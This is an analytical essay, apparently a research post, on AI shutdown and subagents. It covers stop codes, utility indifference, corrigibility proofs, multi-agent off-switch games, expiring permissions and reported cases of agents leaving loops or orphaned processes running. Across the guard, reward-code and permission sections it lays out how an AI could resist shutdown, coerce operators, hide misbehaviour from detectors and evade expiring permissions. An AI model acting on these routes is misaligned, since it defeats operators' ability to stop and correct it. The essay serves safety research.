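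Turchin and Denkenberger consider this problem in an AI that has spread across a galaxy. It could not closely control its distant robots, because messages would take so long to reach them. Some might revolt, and a command from the centre might not stop them. Even nearby subagents would be just as free if their parent sent no commands.

In 2011, a commenter on another forum imagined the aftermath. The AI wrecks itself by reaching its maximum in a way its designers did not foresee. All that remains is a small loop of pleasure in a pile of components that are still switched on. People designed these components as parts of an intelligent machine, which then altered them in strange ways. As a result, they behave more like an ecosystem and evolve into several selfish new species. When others objected, the commenter said the scenario was meant as amusing science fiction, not a serious argument.

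For the leftover programs to become an ecosystem, as in the joke, they would have to copy themselves with small differences that affected how well the copies survived. None of the three programs in the workshop copies itself, but a subagent that can start its own subagents might. If 100 such programs and their descendants each started an average of 1.1 others before ending, there would be about 11,700 after 50 generations. With an average of 0.9, there would probably be one or none. A satisfied parent would no longer keep the average below 1, but a shortage of computers might.

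### Verifiers and guards

The ordering script and the delivery agent are left over from the AI's normal work. An AI might also start subagents because it expects to stop acting.

Vincent Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), raises this possibility for a different kind of system, an AI whose main goal is to be turned off. He warns that before shutting down, it might "spin off a bunch of additional powerful AI systems", for example to ensure that it had succeeded. It would have a reason to do this because it could not check anything after shutting down. Conitzer also notes that if pressing the shutdown button did not actually turn the AI off, it might gather resources to make sure it had pressed the button, or press it many times.

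The same reasoning applies to an AI that expects to be idle rather than switched off. The workshop AI had reason to build a machine to check and repair its order, and that machine would be such a subagent. Once the machine is running, the AI can stop thinking about the order.

The AI is still slightly short of the maximum when it starts the verifier, so it is not yet indifferent, and the first three premises do not rule out this action. The AI may then become idle, as premise 3 implies, while the verifier continues to count clips. Operators who saw the AI become idle could easily conclude that the whole project was over.

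The AI would also have a reason to give such a subagent a goal of its own. Suppose a reward maximiser builds a guard to keep its register at 1. If the guard took its goal from the register, that goal would be fully met as soon as the register reached 1, which is when the guard's work is supposed to begin. The AI would do better to build a guard whose goal is to keep the register at 1 for as long as possible. Guards would therefore tend to resemble the delivery agent, which the stop code does not affect, except that their task would have no end.

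The guards' behaviour would depend on the parent's goal. A shutdown-seeking AI's guards would try to keep it off. Its operators would presumably want that too, although they might not want several new and powerful systems in the world. A reward maximiser's guards, which are the protective subagents in Armstrong's objection, would oppose anyone who tried to reset the register.

An AI capable of this could probably guard the register itself, so it would need a reason to delegate. It might expect the extreme reward to impair its thinking, expect people to switch it off, or want several guards in case one failed. If each guard had a 10 percent chance of failing when people tried to reset the register, and the guards failed independently, the chance of all of them failing would be 1 percent with two guards and 0.1 percent with three.

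But a guard is also a risk to the AI that builds it. Turchin and Denkenberger describe a "father AI" that creates a "child AI", tests it and decides to end it, while the child resists. If each guard had a 1 percent chance of turning against the workshop AI, a second guard would still be worth building, because it would add about 1 percentage point of new risk but reduce the risk of a reset by 9 points. A third would add about the same new risk and reduce the risk of a reset by only 0.9 points, so the AI would build only two. An AI that did not know how to give its subagents reliable goals might build no guards at all, for much the same reason that people worry about building the AI.

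Verifiers already exist in a modest form. When a subagent in *ArcticSwarm* completes a task, it returns to a common pool, keeps the record of its work, and becomes a reviewer the next time it is idle. This shows that a subagent can keep running after it finishes a task, even in an ordinary product. But the system's designers chose this arrangement to improve the research, so it is not evidence that an AI would create verifiers on its own.

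### Subagents that need their parent

Premise 4 is more plausible if subagents cannot work without their parent. They may depend on it for computing power, passwords or instructions. How much this supports the premise depends on whether the parent must act, or only exist, for them to keep working.

Suppose the delivery agent runs inside the AI's own program and would end if that program ended. A satisfied AI has no reason to do anything, but its program is still in memory, so the delivery agent keeps running inside it. Sharing a computer with the parent does not stop subagents either, since an idle parent may leave them more of the computer's capacity.

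If the delivery agent instead needs the AI to renew a password every morning, it will lose access to the supplier's website on Tuesday. The ordering script would lose access in the same way, but it would only try again each night. The delivery agent has a goal, so it has a reason to look for another way in. It might have obtained its own password before the AI stopped, if it had foreseen that the AI could fail.

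A subagent that waits for instructions after each task would also fall idle soon after its parent. Time limits can stop a subagent without any action by the parent. *EffGen* (2026), a system for running small language models as agents, by default gives each subagent half as much time as its parent and cleans it up after it has run. Such a subagent might keep running for a few minutes after its parent was satisfied, but it could not become a permanent guard.

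Other systems are designed to reduce this dependence. In *Prime Agent* (2026), a background service manages the main agent and its subagents, and they all keep running when the program that created them disconnects. Cloudflare's developer guide *Long-running agents* describes agents that use no computing power while idle and wake when a message or scheduled alarm arrives. Their stored data and schedules survive restarts, but timers and unfinished requests held only in working memory are lost if the system unloads the agent. The workshop's nightly orders could therefore continue or stop, depending on where the AI had stored the timetable.

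Some systems may have no subagents. A single neural network could control the presses, the cart and the ordering directly. If it stopped sending commands, all three would stop, though wire it had already ordered would still arrive. But an AI as capable as the one Turchin had in mind might avoid this design. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that a less centralised AI, built more like the internet, might withstand faults better but would be more prone to wars between its parts. An AI that expected faults or interference would have a reason to divide its work this way, and if the work could continue after a breakdown at the centre, it could probably continue after a stop code too.

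### Cases from 2025 and 2026

AI agents have already left programs running after finishing their work. The best documented case is in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), in which twenty researchers spent two weeks looking for weaknesses in agents that could use email, chat and a file system. A user asked an agent called Ash to look for recently changed files and to keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash waited about three minutes, found the files stable and finished.

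The user then asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to monitor whether the file went out of date. Ash started two scripts, one to monitor the file and one to update it, and said the setup was complete. Both scripts looped with no stopping condition. When the user asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash answered that this would waste resources and be hard to end later. It left the two scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

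In another test, a user told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to reply to each other's messages. They exchanged messages for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Flux also created a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely.

The scripts and the scheduled job resemble the workshop's ordering script in that they had no goals and outlasted the requests that led to them. But the scripts kept running because Ash had written them with no stopping condition, after a request the user had designed to cause a loop, and not because Ash had reached a maximum and become indifferent. The researchers wanted to show that such failures were possible and did not estimate how common they were.

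Users of coding agents have reported many similar faults. A reply in *Possible memory leak with test command?*, a thread about a December 2025 version of the coding program Cursor, says it is a known issue that an agent's background processes do not shut down properly after a session. *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes* reports that several test programs were still using the processor after the user closed Cursor. A report about Google's Antigravity, *[Bug] All MCP server processes are orphaned after conversation ends*, describes helper programs that accumulate with each conversation until the computer runs out of memory.

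These reports mostly concern helper programs and test runs, which are not agents. SynapseAI's *Task tool subagent processes not terminated after parent session ends (Linux)* comes closer to premise 4 because it describes Claude Code subagents that remained after their parent session ended, even when the session ended normally. It is a third party's copy of a bug report, so it is weaker evidence than a statement from the developer.

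The display can also mislead people about what is still running. AI in Testing Daily's *Cross-Layer Cancellation and Orphaned Execution Fencing in Agentic Testing* (2026) warns software testers that a task marked as cancelled may still have active subagents and background programs. Conversely, a Cursor user reports in *Subagent panel stuck on "Starting up"; Stop All does nothing* that subagents still appeared to be starting about two hours after they had finished. Attempts to clean up can also go wrong. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes an agent that tried to end some duplicate programs but ended every Python program, including itself.

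Some programs keep running because their designers want them to. Anthropic's *agent view*, a guide to a Claude Code feature, explains that a session continues after the user closes the window that lists it, so the user can leave and return. The agent has not lost its goal or abandoned a subagent.

The nearest case to a project that outlived its agent comes from one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that an agent running out of computing budget handed its accumulated work to a successor with more resources. The agent arranged for its work to continue, as an AI that built a verifier would, but it did so because it was short of resources, not because it was satisfied.

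None of these cases shows a satisfied AI leaving its subagents running because it no longer had a reason to stop them. Researchers could test for this with an agent that normally shuts down its subagents when they are no longer needed. If the agent stopped shutting them down when researchers fixed its reward at the maximum, but kept shutting them down when they left its reward alone, satisfaction would be a likely cause. The existing cases support only the assumption that many programs run until something stops them, but that is enough to make premise 4 unreliable for an AI built from similar software.

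## Ways to make subagents stop with the agent that started them

Many programs run until something stops them, so designers who want subagents to stop with their parent need to provide a way to stop them. They can make a complete shutdown part of the parent's goal, require every new agent to accept shutdown orders, or give each subagent a permission to run that expires. In the paperclip workshop, the delivery agent is the hardest of the three programs to stop because it has its own copy of the goal and a reason to continue after the AI goes idle.

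### Telling the AI to stop everything it controls

In a 2011 forum thread, *The Friendly AI Game*, participants proposed utility functions for a safe AI, and others explained how a superhuman AI could cause a terrible result by following them. One participant proposed an AI that would shut itself down after completing its goal. It could not then act or even calculate until someone outside restarted it, and it would get infinite utility for reaching this state. The participant assumed that the AI would control any nanobots it had built and could shut them down too.

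Another participant asked how to describe such a command, and said "Shut down anything you have control over" sounded like the sort of event they were trying to avoid.

The command is too broad if the AI controls things that people need. Suppose the workshop AI also manages the power supply of a clinic next door. The AI would have to cut the clinic's power to complete its own shutdown, and the infinite utility would outweigh any harm to the patients.

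The same command is too narrow if the AI can give up control. Before shutting down, the workshop AI could give the delivery agent its own server and passwords. The AI would then no longer control the delivery agent, so the command would not cover it. A more independent subagent is less likely to be covered by the command and harder for people to stop.

The instruction "Shut down everything you started" would apply to the delivery agent but not to the clinic's supply, if someone else had set that up. But it would also apply to a sprinkler program that the AI had started to protect the building, and it might not apply to an old program that the AI had rewritten for its own purposes.

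Another participant in the thread suggested running the AI in a simulated world containing something that would set its utility to the highest possible number and then halt the simulation. This resembles Turchin's stop code, but the halt would also stop every subagent inside the simulation, even if the AI had no list of them. The participant expected that an AI that escaped would return to collect its maximum utility. A critic answered that the AI could send a subroutine back to collect it, then stay outside and fill the universe with bad poetry. The halt would then stop the subroutine but not the AI that sent it.

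### Requiring every new agent to be corrigible

An AI is corrigible if it lets its operators correct it or shut it down and does not work against them. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) includes the rule that a corrigible AI should create subagents only if they are corrigible too.

This is a different aim from making premise 4 true. A corrigible delivery agent would keep working after its parent fell idle, until a person told it to stop. It would then obey, but the operators would still have to know that it existed.

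Designers might try to enforce the rule by lowering the AI's utility whenever it builds an agent without a shutdown button. Soares and colleagues consider this unsatisfactory, because the AI still has a reason to look for harmful plans that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They would prefer an AI that has no reason to look for harmful plans.

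One attempt at this is **utility indifference**, which Armstrong introduced. Soares and colleagues study it in a simple model where the AI acts, people either press a shutdown button or don't, and the AI acts again. The AI has a normal utility function for its work and a shutdown utility function that applies if someone presses the button.

The two functions need to balance. If the AI expects a utility of 0.9 from working and 0.2 from shutting down, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If it expects 1.5 from shutting down, it has a reason to get someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. Utility indifference removes both reasons by adding a compensation to the shutdown utility:

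compensation = expected normal utility if nobody presses − expected shutdown utility if someone presses

The AI then expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues show that it will shut itself down if someone presses the button, and that it will not give up anything just to make a press more or less likely.

But the compensation also removes the AI's reason to keep its subagents stoppable. Suppose the workshop AI can write either of two versions of the delivery agent. The stoppable version takes longer to write, so only 990 of the 1,000 clips arrive on time, while the unstoppable version delivers them all. The shutdown utility is 1 if everything stops and 0 if the delivery agent keeps going.

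| | Stoppable version | Unstoppable version |
|---|---|---|
| Utility if nobody presses the button | 0.99 | 1 |
| Shutdown utility if someone presses it | 1 | 0 |
| Compensation | −0.01 | 1 |
| Total if someone presses it | 0.99 | 1 |

The AI chooses the unstoppable version because it is better by 0.01 whether or not anyone presses the button. Without the compensation, and with a 10 percent chance of a press, the stoppable version would have an expected utility of 0.991 and the unstoppable one only 0.9. The compensation cancels the loss that should have discouraged the AI from choosing the unstoppable version.

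Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the unstoppable subagent's advantage is and however badly that subagent scores on the shutdown utility function. In their example, an AI that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines halt when someone presses the button. If software with and without this feature were equally good for its work, the AI would be indifferent, and its tie-breaking rule would decide whether people could stop the machines.

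The technique can also give an AI a reason to build a device that presses the button. Soares and colleagues describe an AI that gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the AI just watches, its expected utility is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the AI's expected utility without a press is 10, and the compensation raises its utility to 10 after a press as well. The AI therefore builds the arm, which is a very simple subagent, and acts as if this could prevent bad luck.

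Soares and colleagues note that Armstrong's own version of the technique does not produce unstoppable subagents in this way, but that it still makes the AI act as if it had false beliefs, so the AI may take bad gambles.

It is also unclear how much an AI should sacrifice to keep its subagents stoppable. An AI that put this above everything else might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down if asked. It is not obvious either what a shutdown should include. If the AI is halfway through constructing a building, stopping the machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but taking the building down first would keep parts of the AI active for hours or days.

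### Counting subagents as part of the shutdown

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) distinguish an AI's decision to obey a shutdown request from the shutdown itself, and count the AI as shut down only if it and all its subagents have stopped. If the workshop AI started an unstoppable delivery agent and then switched itself off on request, it would fail their test, even though its last decision was to obey.

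They call an AI "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** if a person orders a shutdown, the AI and its subagents are certain to stop.
- **Vigilance:** the AI makes sure that the person orders a shutdown whenever letting it continue would be worse, on average, than stopping it.
- **Caution:** stopping the AI would not, on average, leave the person below a neutral level of utility.

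Carey and Everitt prove that the person's expected utility is then at least neutral. The person orders a shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and everything stops. The outcome is therefore always at least as good as stopping, which is at least neutral on average.

The caution condition prevents the AI from becoming indispensable. If it had put its subagents in charge of the clinic's electricity, people might never dare to order a shutdown, and the AI could meet the other two conditions without ever having to stop.

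These conditions describe a safe AI but not how to build one. Carey and Everitt discuss a variant of utility indifference called causal indifference, in which the AI evaluates its plans as if something outside its influence had decided whether the order would come. In the workshop, designers could give equal weight to the cases with and without an order. The stoppable delivery agent would then score (0.99 + 1) / 2 = 0.995 and the unstoppable one (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, so the AI would choose the stoppable one. It would also have no reason to influence the button, because the weights would stay the same whatever it did.

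But causal indifference gives the AI no reason to keep people informed. Its delivery agent might be willing to stop, but the only people who could order it to stop might not know it was running. Carey and Everitt concluded in 2023 that no existing algorithm made an AI accept correction in all plausible toy examples.

### Five goals in order of priority

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes a design intended to meet all the requirements that Soares and colleagues set out, including the one about subagents. The AI's utility has five components, in order of priority:

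1. **Deference.** The AI scores 1 for waiting for a person's approval and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. **Access to the switch.** It loses utility if it changes the chance that the off switch will work.
3. **Truthfulness.** It scores 1 if everything it tells people is true and −1 otherwise.
4. **Caution.** It loses utility for changing which other goals would be achievable, compared with doing nothing.
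5. **The task.** It gets a limited reward for its ordinary work.

The AI multiplies each of these components by a weight and adds the results, and the gaps between the weights enforce the priorities. For example, suppose the task reward can range from −1 to 1 and the smallest penalty for a lack of caution is 0.1. Weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 would then meet Nayebi's conditions. The task can change the total by at most 2, while the smallest lapse in caution lowers it by 0.1 × 21 = 2.1. Acting without approval lowers the total by 68, which is more than the AI could gain from truthfulness, caution and the task combined.

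If a stop code raised only the task reward to its maximum, this AI would not become indifferent, because it would still score higher for waiting than for acting without approval. But it would also lose utility by switching itself off, so it would keep suggesting actions and asking for permission.

Nayebi defines "spawn", the action that starts a new agent, so that every new agent inherits the five components and passes them on to its own subagents. Soares and colleagues were looking for an AI that would choose to keep its subagents stoppable, whereas Nayebi's AI can only spawn agents that have the same values as itself.

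Nayebi then proves a limit on the probability that, at any point in a fixed number of rounds, the AI will act without approval, lie or do something irreversible. The proof allows for small errors in what the AI has learned about its five components and in how well it plans. But it also assumes that three safety margins, which depend on the gaps between the weights, are all larger than

2γ / (1 − γ) × M

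Here γ is the discount factor, as in the model by Everitt and colleagues, and M is the sum of the four safety weights and the largest weighted task reward.

This assumption is very restrictive. One of the margins is always smaller than the weight on caution, and M is more than four times that weight because the other three safety weights are larger. The assumption can therefore hold only if 8γ / (1 − γ) is less than 1, so γ must be below 1/9. This limits the theorem to agents that give the next step less than a ninth of the weight they give the present one, and such short-sighted agents would have little reason to build guards.

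The limit on the probability of failure also rises quickly with the number of rounds. If γ is 0.1, the limit for ten rounds is about 1.1 billion times the limit for one. The real probability might be much lower, but the theorem gives a useful guarantee over ten rounds only if the errors are extremely small.

An AI might also start a subagent without using the spawn action. The workshop AI could write an ordering script with the same command it uses for any other file, and schedule it to run every night. The AI would ask for approval first, but the approver would have to recognise that the file was a program that could run on its own. Designers who rely on inheritance therefore have to identify every action that can start an agent.

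Inheritance also fails if someone tampers with a subagent's values. Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. The proof relies on the halting problem, the result that no program can determine for every other program whether it will ever stop. Checking an agent over a fixed number of steps is feasible, but doesn't guarantee how a leftover subagent would behave afterwards. Nayebi first described the design as implementable, but cautions in the published version that it is not a ready-made solution for current language models.

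### Agents that are stoppable alone but not together

A group of subagents might not accept a shutdown even if each of them would accept it when acting alone. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) studies this by extending a game with a single agent. In the original game, an AI is unsure how good its plan is, and it can carry out the plan, switch itself off or wait for a person to decide. Waiting is useful because the person knows more, but the person sometimes makes mistakes.

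In the paper's main example, two AI agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm. Each agent can launch its campaign without permission, scrap it, or let the marketing manager decide. The manager knows how profitable each campaign would be but does not always choose the better option. If a campaign is worth 1 and the alternative is worth 0, for instance, the manager approves the campaign about 73 percent of the time.

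If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget, and the total profit is 0.4 times campaign 1's profit plus 0.6 times campaign 2's. Each agent expects its own campaign to make 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, and both are very uncertain. The table gives the profit agent 1 expects, followed by the profit agent 2 expects.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
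| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 scraps** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 scraps its campaign, agent 1 prefers waiting (worth 0.49) to launching (worth 0.48). Agent 2 has the same preference if agent 1 scraps its campaign. Each agent is therefore corrigible on its own. But if agent 2 waits, agent 1 does better by launching (0.41 against 0.39). Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 also does better by launching (0.10 against 0.03). The only stable outcome is that both launch without permission.

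The agents do this because an agent that waits would let the manager run only the other agent's campaign, which it expects to lose money. If agent 2 is certain to launch, adding campaign 1 changes the profit by 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns. Agent 1 expects this change to be about 0.38. Agrawal and colleagues show that an agent with this kind of uncertainty will wait only if the expected change is at most half its variance, which here is 0.16. Agent 1's expected change is above that limit, so it doesn't let the manager decide.

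The result depends on how the agents' actions combine. If the total profit were the sum of the two campaigns' profits, agents that would wait when alone would also wait together, and the same is true of any number of agents. But a small extra profit from running both campaigns can change this. Suppose the extra is 0.15. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign would wait when alone, but if the other agent launches, it expects to add 0.55. This is above its limit of 0.5, so it launches too.

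The agents in the example also disagree sharply about which campaign is better. Subagents that start with the same information from their parent might agree more. If agent 1 expected both campaigns to do equally well, it would wait even if agent 2 launched. But the delivery agents in the workshop could start to disagree as they gathered different information, and an idle parent would not correct them. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the agents decide at the same time and cannot communicate, and note that communication might help or make matters worse. Operators should therefore test whether they can stop the whole group of subagents, as well as each member.

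### Permission that expires

Engineers faced a similar problem with ordinary programs long before AI agents. In a remote procedure call, a program on one computer asks another computer to do some work. If the first computer crashes, the second may keep working even though the caller is gone. This leftover work, called an orphan, wastes resources and can act on inconsistent data.

Nelson (1981), in *Remote Procedure Call*, describes a method called extermination, in which each computer keeps a permanent list of the computers it has called. After a crash, it tells them to end the orphaned work, and they pass the order on to any computers they have called. This adds almost no work during normal operation, but it can fail if one of the computers is unavailable. If computer B called C, and C called D, then B cannot finish cleaning up while C is down, and D may still be working.

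Extermination begins when the caller recovers from its crash. The workshop AI would not have crashed after receiving the stop code and would have no reason to stop its subagents, so someone else would need its list of subagents to stop them.

Nelson also describes a method called expiration, which does not need a list. Each remote task inherits a time limit from the task that started it, and every computer ends any task that has passed its limit. The computers need clocks that agree, but they do not need to communicate, so the method works even when the network is down. Its main disadvantage is that too short a limit ends useful work. Nelson therefore recommends setting a long limit, trying extermination first, and waiting for the limit only if extermination fails.

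The robot cart's hourly permit in the earlier example is a time limit that the parent can renew. Unlike corrigibility, such a limit would make subagents stop with their parent even if nobody knew the subagents existed. It would also work whatever the subagents' goals were, as long as they could not interfere with it.

Subagents that start their own subagents can delay the stop. If each agent can grant permission for a full hour, the delivery agent could renew its subagent's permission just before stopping, and that subagent could do the same for the next. A chain of five could take up to five hours to stop. Nelson's rule of inheritance prevents this, because no subagent can grant a permission that expires later than its own.

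A longer limit can make accidental stops much rarer. Suppose the AI sends a renewal every ten minutes, and each message has a 1 percent chance of getting lost. If a single lost message ends a subagent's permission, the subagent has about a 76 percent chance of losing it at least once in a day. If it takes three lost messages in a row, the chance falls to about 0.014 percent, but the subagent can run for up to half an hour after the AI stops.

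Some tasks also shouldn't end as soon as their permission expires. As with the null action, some machines need several more steps to stop safely. Designers can allow for this with a short shutdown procedure, but a subagent that can extend the procedure could use it to keep running.

Expiring permissions stop subagents only if the renewals stop. A satisfied AI that breaks ties by continuing its current plan might keep renewing every permission, and so might a separate automatic routine. Operators could avoid this by renewing the permissions themselves. But they could then give the AI an expiring permission too and stop it by not renewing that permission, so they would no longer need a stop code.

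The method also fails if a subagent can renew its own permission. To finish its order, the delivery agent might copy the AI's password, set its computer's clock back every hour, or move to a computer that does not enforce the limit. So something the subagent cannot change has to enforce the limit, such as the operating system of a computer it does not control. An AI that wanted guards to protect its reward would first look for computers without such limits to run them on.

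## Maximal reward as a way to stop an AI

Unlike expiring permissions, a stop code relies on the AI wanting to be stopped. But an AI that values the code can start choosing plans to obtain it as soon as it learns the code exists, perhaps years before any emergency.

The two versions of Turchin's *Wireheading bomb* differ in who decides when the AI gets its maximal reward. In the version with open scoring code, the AI decides, and it may stop itself before it has done much work. In the version with a stop code, the operators decide, and until they do, the AI keeps running with an enormous reward that it can't yet get.

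### Hackable rewards as a safety valve

The LessWrong debate about hackable rewards began with a 2019 post. Its author started from Bach's joke and added that an AI that can hack its reward has no need to become more intelligent. Hackable rewards would therefore act as a mild safety valve, because many AIs would stop developing before they became superintelligent. Research that makes AIs uninterested in tampering with their rewards could remove this protection, so the author suggested that moderate progress in safety might be far more dangerous than very little.

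A critic replied that even if such an AI did not defend its reward, its builder would shut it down and try another design, which would probably still be unsafe. Lenat similarly changed Eurisko's design by putting its scoring code out of its reach.

Suppose 90 percent of new designs would hack their rewards and stop, 9 percent would work safely and 1 percent would be dangerous. A developer who tried one design and then gave up would have a 1 percent chance of disaster. A developer who replaced every design that stopped would continue until one either worked or did harm, and the chance of harm would be 1 in 10, the same as if the designs that stop did not exist. Those designs give the developer ten attempts on average instead of one, but the extra time reduces the danger only if somebody learns from the failures.

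The post's author replied that AIs become superintelligent through training rather than starting out that way. A system built without much thought for safety has to pass through a stage when tampering is easier than becoming more capable, and it might never get past it. The critic found this more plausible than Bach's joke but did not see how anyone could keep tampering easy. People want AIs that do something other than hack their rewards, the critic argued, so developers will secure whatever channels their AIs exploit, even if safety researchers refuse to help.

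### What the code is worth before anyone enters it

Suppose the workshop AI is a reward maximiser that would get 1,000 units of reward from the stop code and 10 from filling the order. It could also threaten to burn the workshop down unless the owner enters the code. If the threat has a 2 percent chance of working, and the owner would destroy the AI after a failed threat, the threat's expected reward is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 units. The AI therefore prefers the threat to filling the order, even though the threat will probably fail. It chooses by comparing expected rewards, whereas Turchin's word "addict" suggests a loss of control.

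| Value of the code | Value of a threat with a 2 percent chance of working | Better plan if work is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | Work |
| 500 | 10 | Either |
| 1,000 | 20 | Threat |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | Threat |
| Infinite | Infinite | Threat, unless work also offers some chance of the code |

The table assumes that the AI gets nothing if its threat fails. If it could go back to work instead, a threat would be worth 0.02 × 1,000 + 0.98 × 10 = 29.8. Even with a code worth only 11, a threat would be worth 0.02 × 11 + 0.98 × 10 = 10.02, slightly more than the 10 from working. Any code worth more than the work would therefore give the AI a reason to make threats. But if the code is worth less than the work, the AI has no reason to accept it, and the operators would again have to stop the AI against its preference.

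A cost for failure leaves some room between these two problems. Suppose the AI could gain 50 by refusing to stop in an emergency. The code then has to be worth more than 50 for the AI to accept it, and less than 500 for the AI not to threaten anyone. A code worth 100 meets both conditions. In general, its value V has to satisfy

g < V < w / p

where g is what the AI would gain by carrying on in the emergency, w is the value of ordinary work and p is the chance that coercion succeeds. With the figures above, no suitable value exists once p reaches 20 percent. A more capable AI is probably better at coercing people and also has more to gain by refusing to stop, so the room shrinks as the AI becomes more dangerous. Designers would also have to estimate p and g for an AI they no longer understand well enough to control.

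An infinite reward, as Turchin proposed, removes the room, because any chance of the code outweighs any finite amount of work. If working also offers some chance of the code, it ties with threatening. Designers could break the tie by having the AI prefer the plan more likely to bring the infinite reward. But the AI would then do anything to raise that chance from 2 percent to 2.1 percent, and the order would matter only between plans with exactly the same chance.

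The AI is unlikely to guess the code. A random 128-bit code has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so an AI making a trillion guesses per second for a year would have about a 1 in 10¹⁹ chance of finding it. If the cryptography is good, the easiest targets are therefore the people who know the code.

Operators could keep the code secret until they needed it, so that the AI would do its ordinary work undisturbed. However, Turchin expected cooperation only from an AI that knew about the code, so in an emergency the operators would have to convince the AI that a string of numbers would give it the greatest possible reward, even though they had a strong motive to deceive it. The AI might also have discovered long before the emergency that its scoring box accepts a special input.

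A participant in another forum discussion suggested having the AI leave the maximal reward out of its planning. The AI would take the reward only if it was easy to get at that moment, and would assume that it would always ignore the reward in future. The workshop AI would then have no reason to threaten the owner, because it would expect not to care about the code by the time he gave in. But the participant did not know how to give an AI this assumption about its future reliably. Without it, the AI would see the reward as a possible interruption to its present plans and would try to keep the owner from entering the code.

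### The reward fuse

A forum user, markacochran, proposed a "reward fuse" that would make the large reward available only in an emergency. If a tripwire detected that the AI had become malignant, the AI's reward system would switch so that shutting down earned the highest reward. The proposal does not cover how the tripwire would recognise malignancy or how designers would protect it.

The first reply set out the same dilemma. If the AI expects more reward after the switch, it will cause a malignant state on purpose. If it expects less, it will fool the detector or disable the tripwire. In the first case the fuse is worse than a stop code, because the AI can set off the tripwire by doing enough harm, without having to persuade anyone to grant the reward.

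In answer, markacochran suggested a trapdoor. Before the switch, the AI would be absolutely prohibited from triggering it, whatever the reward. After the switch, the old reward system would no longer apply. A critic objected that the AI can foresee the switch, so its present utility function has to assign some value to the situations around it. An absolute prohibition would stop the AI from triggering the switch deliberately, but would also give it a strong reason to hide its misbehaviour from the detector. The critic thought designers could avoid this only by giving the AI false beliefs about what might happen to it. Utility indifference is another attempt to remove both the incentive to trigger the switch and the incentive to hide misbehaviour, though it has the problems with subagents that Soares and colleagues found.

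The critic also objected that a trigger is needed only if the AI's goal is already wrong, because an AI with the right goal would not do the harm that activates the trigger. If the goal is wrong, the designers failed to anticipate something, and the critic saw no way to repair that from inside the same goal. The critic thought only an outside control that overrides the utility function would help.

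This objection also applies to the stop code. The operators would be relying on the AI to value the code as they intended, after failing to give it the other values they wanted. But making it value the code may be much easier, because an AI could learn to want one recognisable event even if nobody knew how to make it care about human welfare.

### Teaching an AI to want a button pressed

*Reward button alignment*, a 2025 forum post, examines an AI of this kind. Its programmers connect the reward function to a physical button on a wall, so the AI gets a reward whenever a person presses the button. After a few presses, the AI should want more, much like a person who has tried an addictive drug. The operators can then promise to press the button in exchange for work.

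The author considers this goal unusually easy to teach because the press is a visible event that always comes just before the reward. A goal such as being helpful has no single event to mark it. The programmers would first let the AI learn about the world, then weaken or remove its competing drives and show it a video feed of the button. They would also have to keep their promises so that the AI trusted them. One commenter objected that human addicts often want to stop wanting the drug. The author replied that people have many other desires that conflict with the addiction, whereas the programmers would have removed such desires from the AI.

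In this account, the AI has to experience some button presses before it wants more, so telling it about the button is not enough. This is a problem for a stop code that operators save for a single emergency, because an AI that learned its goals this way would have no experience of the code and might not care about it. In that case, it would not threaten anyone to get the code, but it would also have no reason to stop for it. If the designers let it experience the maximal reward in training, they would create the desire that Turchin's commenter feared.

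An operator could get a great deal of work from the AI by promising to press the button. In the post's example, the operator gives the AI \$100,000 and promises to press the button if he can later withdraw \$1 billion from the same account. After withdrawing the money, he waits a year before pressing the button, while lawyers and accountants look for crimes and other tricks. He does not need to understand how the AI made the money. But the AI cares about the button being pressed and not about the operator, so the arrangement lasts only until the AI can manipulate him or seize the button. It would then probably want to wipe out most or all people, if it could, to keep them from interfering. The author calls the plan terrible and analyses it because other people will be tempted to try it.

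If the operators ask the AI for a better way of making AIs safe and press the button when the answer seems good, the AI might offer a plan that convinces people but does not work, since even experts disagree about which plans would work. The operators could have a second copy of the AI criticise the plan, but both copies would gain from controlling their buttons and might cooperate to do so.

The post also quotes an idea from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) that resembles Turchin's code. Before building the AI, its designers generate secret strings of numbers, called cryptographic reward tokens, and make the AI value receiving them. The operators hand out the tokens one at a time while the AI cooperates, and destroy the rest if it tries to seize them. The first token gives the AI 99 percent of its maximum utility, the second gives 99 percent of what remains, and so on.

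Bostrom's figures show why the AI might cooperate. Suppose that cooperating carries a 1 percent risk of losing each token, while defecting carries a 2 percent risk of losing the next one. Suppose also that the remaining tokens have a total utility of 1. The next token always holds most of the remaining value, in this case 0.99. Cooperation is then worth 0.99, while defection is worth at most 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.01 = 0.9802, even if it guarantees every later token. The AI therefore has little to gain from a long-term plan to seize the supply.

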